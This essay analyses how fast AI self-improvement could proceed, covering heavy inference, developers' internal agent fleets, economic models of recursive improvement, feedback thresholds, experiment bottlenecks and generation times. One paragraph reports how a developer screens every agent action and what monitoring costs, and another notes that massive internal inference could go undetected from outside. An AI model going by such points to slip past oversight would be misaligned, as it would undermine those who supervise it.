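Most of Ord's other changes softened his conclusions about policy. In February, he wrote that heavy inference could undermine rules based on training compute, since a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times the inference. By October, he thought it complicated these rules but didn't necessarily make them useless. He also now expected it to reduce the benefit of stealing a model's parameters only "somewhat". A thief would still need chips to run a large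 AI workforce, but could use heavy inference on a few dangerous tasks.

### Earlier but scarcer

Whether heavy inference slows a takeoff depends on what would have happened without it. Ord compares heavy inference with a world in which more pretraining produces the same ability on the same day. But if pretraining has stalled, the alternative may be to wait until ordinary reasoning effort is enough. The table compares the three cases for a fleet that could run a million workers at ordinary effort, assuming costs fall 100-fold in two to three years.

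| Route to human-level work | Workers at first | Workers two to three years later |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Heavy inference | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Waiting for ordinary effort to suffice | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Heavy inference gives the developer 10,000 workers two to three years sooner than waiting would, without reducing the number it has later. Waiting might also take longer than the table assumes, because developers lower costs partly by distilling expensive systems. I think the comparison with waiting is the more relevant one if pretraining really has stalled, and by that comparison heavy inference seems to speed up takeoff rather than slow it.

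The head start has limits. Ord says developers can't simply increase inference compute by a factor of a million, because models lose coherence over longer chains of reasoning unless RL trains them to stay coherent.

A developer can choose which tasks get the scarce AI workers, because it can use 1,000 times the inference on one hard problem without spending more on the others, whereas more pretraining makes every answer more expensive. AI research is an obvious candidate. In the world economy, 10,000 workers would hardly be noticeable, but Epoch AI estimates that the frontier AI companies have only about 10,000 staff in total, and not all of them are researchers. If the 10,000 AI workers were as good as these people, they would double the companies' workforce, and they could also work nights and weekends.

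With 1% as many researchers, a workforce might do more than 1% as much research. If AI researchers duplicate one another's work as much as the agents in Ord's swarms, with λ between 0.5 and 0.7, the smaller workforce would do 4% to 10% as much. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell similarly argues that the difficulty of dividing research and recombining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

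Ord worries most about a company using something like a million times the normal inference on important internal tasks. This could be hard to detect from outside, because if the company has a billion users who each set one task a day, one such internal task takes only 0.1% of the compute used for a day of user tasks.

### What developers run on their own research

Developers already use a lot of inference on their own research, though most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic says about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026 (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). It also says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. It didn't work fully autonomously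 in any area Anthropic measured.

These agents are not equivalent to 30,000 researchers. Some may be waiting for a program to finish or doing routine work, and the count doesn't measure how much useful research they complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which AI systems rerun the code behind published papers. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. But a reproduced result is much easier to check than a choice of which new question to investigate.

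The agents may use only a small share of Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about 460 tokens per second for each H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents generated 50 tokens per second without a break, together they would need about 3,300 H100-equivalents. That is 0.3% of the 1.19 million that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Claude may need more compute per token than GPT-5, and long contexts make chips less efficient, so the real share could easily be ten times higher. About a quarter of Anthropic's compute would be enough to give every agent 100 times the reasoning if the share is 0.3%, but only ten times if it is 3%.

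Supervision also takes compute. Anthropic says it screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. The Rundown AI reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work being monitored. That would reduce the number of workers by about a sixth, which is small compared with a factor of 100.

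The available compute is less than a developer's total, because the developer also needs compute to serve customers, train models and run experiments. Relying on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, with the research cost spread over several years. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for customer inference and half for research and development. Epoch AI also found that final training runs account for a minority of AI companies' research and development compute. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

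None of these figures isolates the compute that AI researchers use. Generating synthetic data and running internal agents are both inference. Anthropic has published one breakdown, for a week in July, in which safety work received about 6% of research compute and about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. Soni notes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic considers these figures conservative because, when compute served safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work.

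Suppose the developer gives half of the fleet in the example to research and development, and uses a tenth of that half to run AI researchers. It can then run 50,000 of them at ordinary effort, but only 500 if each needs 100 times as much reasoning. Using the entire research half would raise the number to 5,000 but leave no compute to test their ideas.

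## How the returns enter models of AI improving AI

A large AI workforce produces a fast takeoff only if its research speeds up later research. A logarithmic benchmark curve doesn't settle whether this happens, because it shows how many points the next increase in compute will add, but not how much more research a system can do for each point gained.

### From benchmark scores to research output

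Let F be effective compute, in units that make the score zero when F is 1. The score is then

S = b ln(F)

where b is the number of points gained each time F grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. On the example benchmark, 30 points per tenfold increase makes b about 13.

Suppose each additional point multiplies research output, Q, by the same factor, e^g. Then

Q ∝ e^(gS) = F^(bg)

Research output grows exponentially with the score, and the score grows with the logarithm of effective compute, so output grows as a power of effective compute, with exponent a = bg. If output were only proportional to the score, it would grow with the logarithm of effective compute.

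Economists have adapted a standard model of human research in which software efficiency, E, grows at the rate

c × Q^k × E^(−d)

Here c is a constant, k is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work (like λ for swarms), and d measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as software improves. With hardware fixed, F rises in proportion to E. If each point multiplies output, the growth rate is proportional to E^(ak − d), so growth accelerates when ak is greater than d and slows when ak is less than d.

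If output is only proportional to the score, the growth rate is proportional to (ln F)^k × E^(−d). This rate may rise until the score reaches bk/d. But when d is positive, E^d eventually outgrows any power of the logarithm, so the growth rate eventually falls toward zero.

The table shows growth rates on the example benchmark relative to the rate at a score of 20%, with k = 1 and d = 0.5.

| Score | Output proportional to score | Output doubles every 30 points | Output rises tenfold every 30 points |
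|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 |

In this example, growth accelerates only if a 30-point gain multiplies research output by more than √10, or about 3.2. The slowdown in the first section's calculation, to a sixth of the earlier speed, depended both on the logarithmic curve and on the assumption that effort grows in proportion to the score.

The value of b also depends on which kind of compute the research makes more efficient. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds three times as many points as a tenfold increase in RL compute. If AI researchers could improve only RL, each point would have to raise the logarithm of research output three times as much to produce equally strong feedback.

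Some economic models count workers instead of using scores. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord explains that these models assume AI can already do research as well as a person. Doubling software efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so a is 1 and growth accelerates if k is greater than d. Ord calls this a labour explosion and considers it something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

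Log-linear returns to inference matter less in this version. If human-level research takes 100 times the usual reasoning compute, the company starts with a hundredth as many AI researchers, but each doubling of efficiency still doubles their number.

### How much research each index point adds

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, roughly estimate the link, using the Epoch Capabilities Index as the score. They take b to be 6.5 points per factor of e in training compute. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the index should rise by 6.5 × ln(12), or about 16 points a year, which fits well with its recent rise of 14 to 16.

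They ask when acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would speed up even if human labour, hardware and other outside inputs stopped growing. In the notation above, the condition is

(k / d) × g × b > 1

The ratio k/d is the return to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Each index point would then have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

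To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point, which makes *a* about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger.

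The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The table shows the threshold recalculated for other estimates of that rate listed in the paper, still assuming that research inputs triple each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Research effort each point must add |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Pretraining at frontier scale | 18% |
| 3× | Pretraining | 15% |
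| 3.5× | The whole software stack | 13% |
| 10× | The whole software stack | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, 9% would already exceed the threshold, but that figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and a METR survey found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point if spread over the same 16 points. Research also needs compute. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, even a real fourfold gain in labour productivity raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

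### How the returns to inference affect the loop

The exchange rate between training and inference compute gives another way to estimate g. Cunningham and colleagues show that if the work of AI researchers depends on both their number and their quality, g equals γ × s, where s is the share of research spending used to run the AI researchers and γ measures how much extra inference compute an index point is worth. They estimate that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, using Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rates. If γ is 0.3, the loop passes the 15% threshold when running AI researchers takes about half of research spending, but if γ is 0.15, the loop falls just short even when running them takes all of it.

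Poor returns to inference therefore strengthen one part of the feedback. If longer reasoning adds little, it takes a lot of it to match a better model, so each improvement in the model is worth more. At Ord's exchange rate, where a 100-fold increase in training compute is equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, the required share is about two-thirds. That figure leaves out reductions in the compute needed to run a model. If that compute fell as fast as the compute needed to train one, the required share under Cunningham and colleagues' range for γ would be between a third and a half.

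The current share is probably much lower. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. If 2,000 researchers each spent $600 a day for 250 days a year, the total would be $300 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and its computing power has grown a lot since then. A few heavy users could push the total far above what the median suggests, but it would have to increase very greatly to reach even a third of research spending.

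That increase may be coming quickly. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so it started at no more than 1%. This suggests that researchers find the agents more useful, but it doesn't measure how much the researchers discover.

### What the developers' measurements show

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. When Anthropic compared decisions about what to do next in AI research, its Claude models from 2025 beat the human researchers' choices half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Recent models outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on some optimisation problems, but they still fail most of the complex debugging problems in the companies'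 tests.

Engineers who write eight times as much code may not be doing eight times as much research, since some of it may be code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. If total research output had even quadrupled, the Epoch index should have risen noticeably faster, unless ideas had become about four times as hard to find over the same period. The index has kept rising at about the same rate, so the gain in research output was probably much smaller, or hasn't yet reached released models.

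However, a steady trend is only weak evidence against a feedback loop that has just become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like that of an epidemic, and shows that it can exceed 1 before anyone sees acceleration. Suppose each improvement leads to another that is 1.1 times as large in the next development cycle. With three cycles a year, improvements are only a third larger after a year, which would be easy to miss in noisy benchmark data. The paper also notes that progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, for instance because companies keep buying chips.

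Two researchers from Cunningham et al. say in a note for METR (2026) that the effect of better models on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the loop. They describe their calibration as very loose and cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### How far software alone could go

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, defines software as everything that improves AI except more or better chips. This includes training algorithms, synthetic data, post-training such as RL, and better ways to use compute while a model runs, as in o3. A successful distillation loop would therefore be a software improvement, but running the same model ten times as long would only use more compute.

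Their central estimate is that each doubling of cognitive research effort doubles software efficiency 1.2 times, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Once AI works as well as human researchers, software progress accelerates if this number is above 1. They estimate about a 50% chance that it would accelerate, ignoring regulation and other human obstacles.

Multiplying their estimate by the current value of a from Cunningham and colleagues gives a feedback strength of 0.56 × 1.2, or about 0.7. The range is 0.2 to 2, which includes both rapid fading and strong acceleration. For the central estimate of 1.2 to hold, a 30-point gain on the example benchmark would have to multiply research output by about 7. The factor would be 2 at the low end of the range and over 300 at the high end.

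Forethought also estimates how much room software has to improve. It supposes that training the first AI as good as the best human experts takes about 10²⁹ operations, and that a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore cut training compute by a factor of 10⁵, and Forethought guesses that software could improve by another factor of 10⁷ beyond that. If the recent relationship between effective compute and capability holds, Forethought equates this combined trillionfold gain with about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because returns are log-linear.

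The speed of the loop determines how quickly those four jumps could happen. Together they span twelve powers of ten in effective training compute, or about 40 doublings. It was doubling about every three months when Davidson and his co-authors wrote, and at that rate the four jumps would take ten years. At the theoretical maximum they estimate, about one doubling a day, the jumps would take 40 days, though Davidson and his co-authors don't predict that anyone will reach that rate.

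Software progress can accelerate with help from other sectors even if it wouldn't on its own. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another, as well as an economy whose growth pays for more research. Suppose that doubling the technology in software or hardware multiplies the rate of new advances in that sector by 2^0.7. Each sector's growth rate would then fall over time if it depended only on its own technology. But if doubling the technology in each sector also multiplies the other's rate of advances by 2^0.4, doubling both multiplies each rate by 2^1.1. The rate of advances more than doubles each time the technology doubles, so growth in both sectors accelerates.

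In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a mathematical singularity within six years. Cunningham and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because their calibration estimates the effect of today's partial automation, while the simulation assumes software research is fully automated. The larger network also moves more slowly where it depends on hardware, because building new chip factories takes years, according to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill.

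### Whether experiments run short of compute

The main dispute about a software-only explosion is whether AIs doing research could make much progress without more chips for their experiments. Experiments already use most research compute, and only about 10% of OpenAI's went to final training runs in 2024. A very large AI workforce might therefore have plenty of ideas but too little compute to test them.

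Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for research effort is

R = (½L^ρ + ½X^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is research labour, X is compute for experiments and σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = √(LX). The table starts with both inputs at 1 and increases only labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with 10,000 times the labour |
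|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research effort, so a software explosion stops almost immediately. At an elasticity of 2, labour can replace most of the missing compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' responses to changes in relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, call the findings inconclusive. The group suggests that AI companies could randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

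Log-linear returns could make the shortage worse. If ideas need testing at the scale of the best current model, and each improvement of a given size takes ten times the compute, then after each improvement the same chips can run only a tenth as many full-size tests. Better software works against this by reducing the compute each test needs. AI researchers might also find bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early or learn more from small experiments.

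However, some ideas may work only at large scale. In a study separate from their work on prices, Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising A further has no effect.

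But companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their compute was growing and they wanted to use it. A workforce with fixed hardware would look for algorithms that suit that constraint. The historical pattern can't show how successful that search would be.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Fast automation seems more likely to overcome a shortage of human labour than a shortage of chips, since automating a task doesn't create compute to test the result.

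Software improvements can also produce only a short burst of progress if AI can help with only some parts of the work. If two necessary processes each take half the compute, making one infinitely efficient only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making inference faster, and less with new model architectures. RL's dependence on verifiers would also favor progress on easily checked work.

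### Generation time and the vertical asymptote

Many economic models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous. When feedback is strong enough, they often predict a vertical asymptote, a date by which capability becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone expects this literally. In a paper for Forethought, he argues that even the mathematical result is harder to obtain once each turn of the feedback loop takes time. He calls this the generation time, which for AI research is the time between one improved system and the next one it helps to build.

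Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and increases at a rate of A² per year. If the improvement is continuous, A reaches infinity after one year. If the system instead improves once a year, adding A² each time, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A stays finite whenever the generation time is fixed, because there are only finitely many rounds before any date and each adds a finite amount.

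An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. This is possible if each round takes half as long as the one before, since rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs whose research doubles the speed of computers, and which then run on the faster computers and double the speed again in half the time. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough to produce an asymptote, because their sum grows without limit.

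Small and shrinking gains are enough to produce an asymptote, meaning unlimited growth in finite time, if their total has no limit and the times taken by each generation add up to a finite number.

Ord thinks the time between generations of AI is very unlikely to shrink towards zero. He therefore expects faster-than-exponential growth without a vertical asymptote to be much more common than the economic models imply. Growth would speed up as AI took over more research and shortened each generation. Once generations could get no shorter, growth might settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as the systems approached some limit.

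For example, suppose feedback is 20% above the threshold for acceleration, d is 1, and full automation suddenly raises research output tenfold. If software efficiency was tripling each year before automation, it reaches infinity in the continuous model after about five and a half months. In that time, a developer whose training runs take three months could finish one new system.

If each generation multiplies effective compute by ten, the Epoch index rises by about 15 points per generation, so a fixed generation time produces linear growth in the index. One generation a year would give close to the current rate of growth. Three-month generations would add about 60 points a year, and one-month generations about 180. Linear growth in the index is therefore compatible with a very fast takeoff.

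Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will reach an asymptote, because that depends on how the loop behaves later. If Cunningham and colleagues' figure rose above 15%, it would be evidence of current acceleration but not much evidence of how far that acceleration would go. Ord wants leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for RL with automatically checked rewards.

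### Whether RL and inference shorten a generation

Ord describes feedback loops that take decades for the next kind of chipmaking machine, months for better pretraining, and seconds for changes to an agent's scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He doesn't estimate how much RL or better use of inference could shorten the whole cycle.

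There are good reasons to think that gains from reinforcement learning and inference could somewhat shorten the time each round of AI improvement takes. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, and that fine-tuning and other post-training take much less. OpenAI announced o3 only about three months after releasing the first version of o1, apparently without pretraining a new base model. Companies can also use a better prompt, a longer reasoning budget or a larger swarm of AI agents immediately.

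But shorter generations help only while each one brings a worthwhile gain. Suppose a company pretrains a new base model every six months and runs RL once a month in between, gaining 8 points, then 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Running RL every week instead would deliver most of those points sooner, but would add only about a quarter of a point to the total before the next base model arrives. Over several years, the pace would still depend mainly on pretraining, unless RL kept finding new improvements in the same base model.

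The automation of research could even lengthen RL runs, since tasks with long experiments slow down each training step.

Under log-linear returns, a company can use an efficiency gain to train better models or to train new ones faster. On the example benchmark, ten times the compute adds 30 points. If a three-month training run becomes ten times as efficient, the company can train a model that scores 30 points higher in the same three months, or match the original score in nine days. It could also split the benefit and gain 15 points in about a month. Without better software or more chips, the next 30 points would take 30 months of training.

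More inference can shorten the research done before a training run, but not the run itself. If each model generation takes three months of research and three of training, making the research ten times as fast cuts the total from six months to 3.3, and reducing research time to zero would save only another nine days.

### How fast or slow a takeoff could be

Takeoff could be fast even if returns on benchmarks don't improve. Once AI can do research as well as people, every saving in running costs lets a company run more AI researchers, and the best available estimates of the return to research are slightly above 1. These researchers can work in swarms, which use tokens inefficiently but finish sooner, and they can improve RL and inference without waiting for a new pretraining run. The feedback would probably grow stronger as models improved. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from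 GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over past models could badly understate how much the next improvement would help research.

The case for a slow takeoff is strongest if human-level research needs scarce compute both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas. Easy improvements would run out, experiments would compete with training for the same chips, and most progress would come in work that is easy to check. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that models will become central to AI development without producing an explosion, because more agents and compute bring more waste and repetition, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. A steadily growing AI workforce could then do little more than offset the increasing effort each gain requires.

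These cases differ less over the first year than over a decade. Suppose full automation raises research output tenfold, but feedback stays at the current estimate of 0.56, well below the threshold. If hardware is fixed and software efficiency was tripling each year before the jump, software would add about 26 points to the Epoch index in the first year, 9 in the second and fewer than 6 in the third, compared with about 7 a year before the jump. The first year would therefore bring more than three and a half years of software progress at the earlier rate.

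Ord similarly argues that if AI made all progress ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, people would have one year to respond to changes that would otherwise have taken ten.
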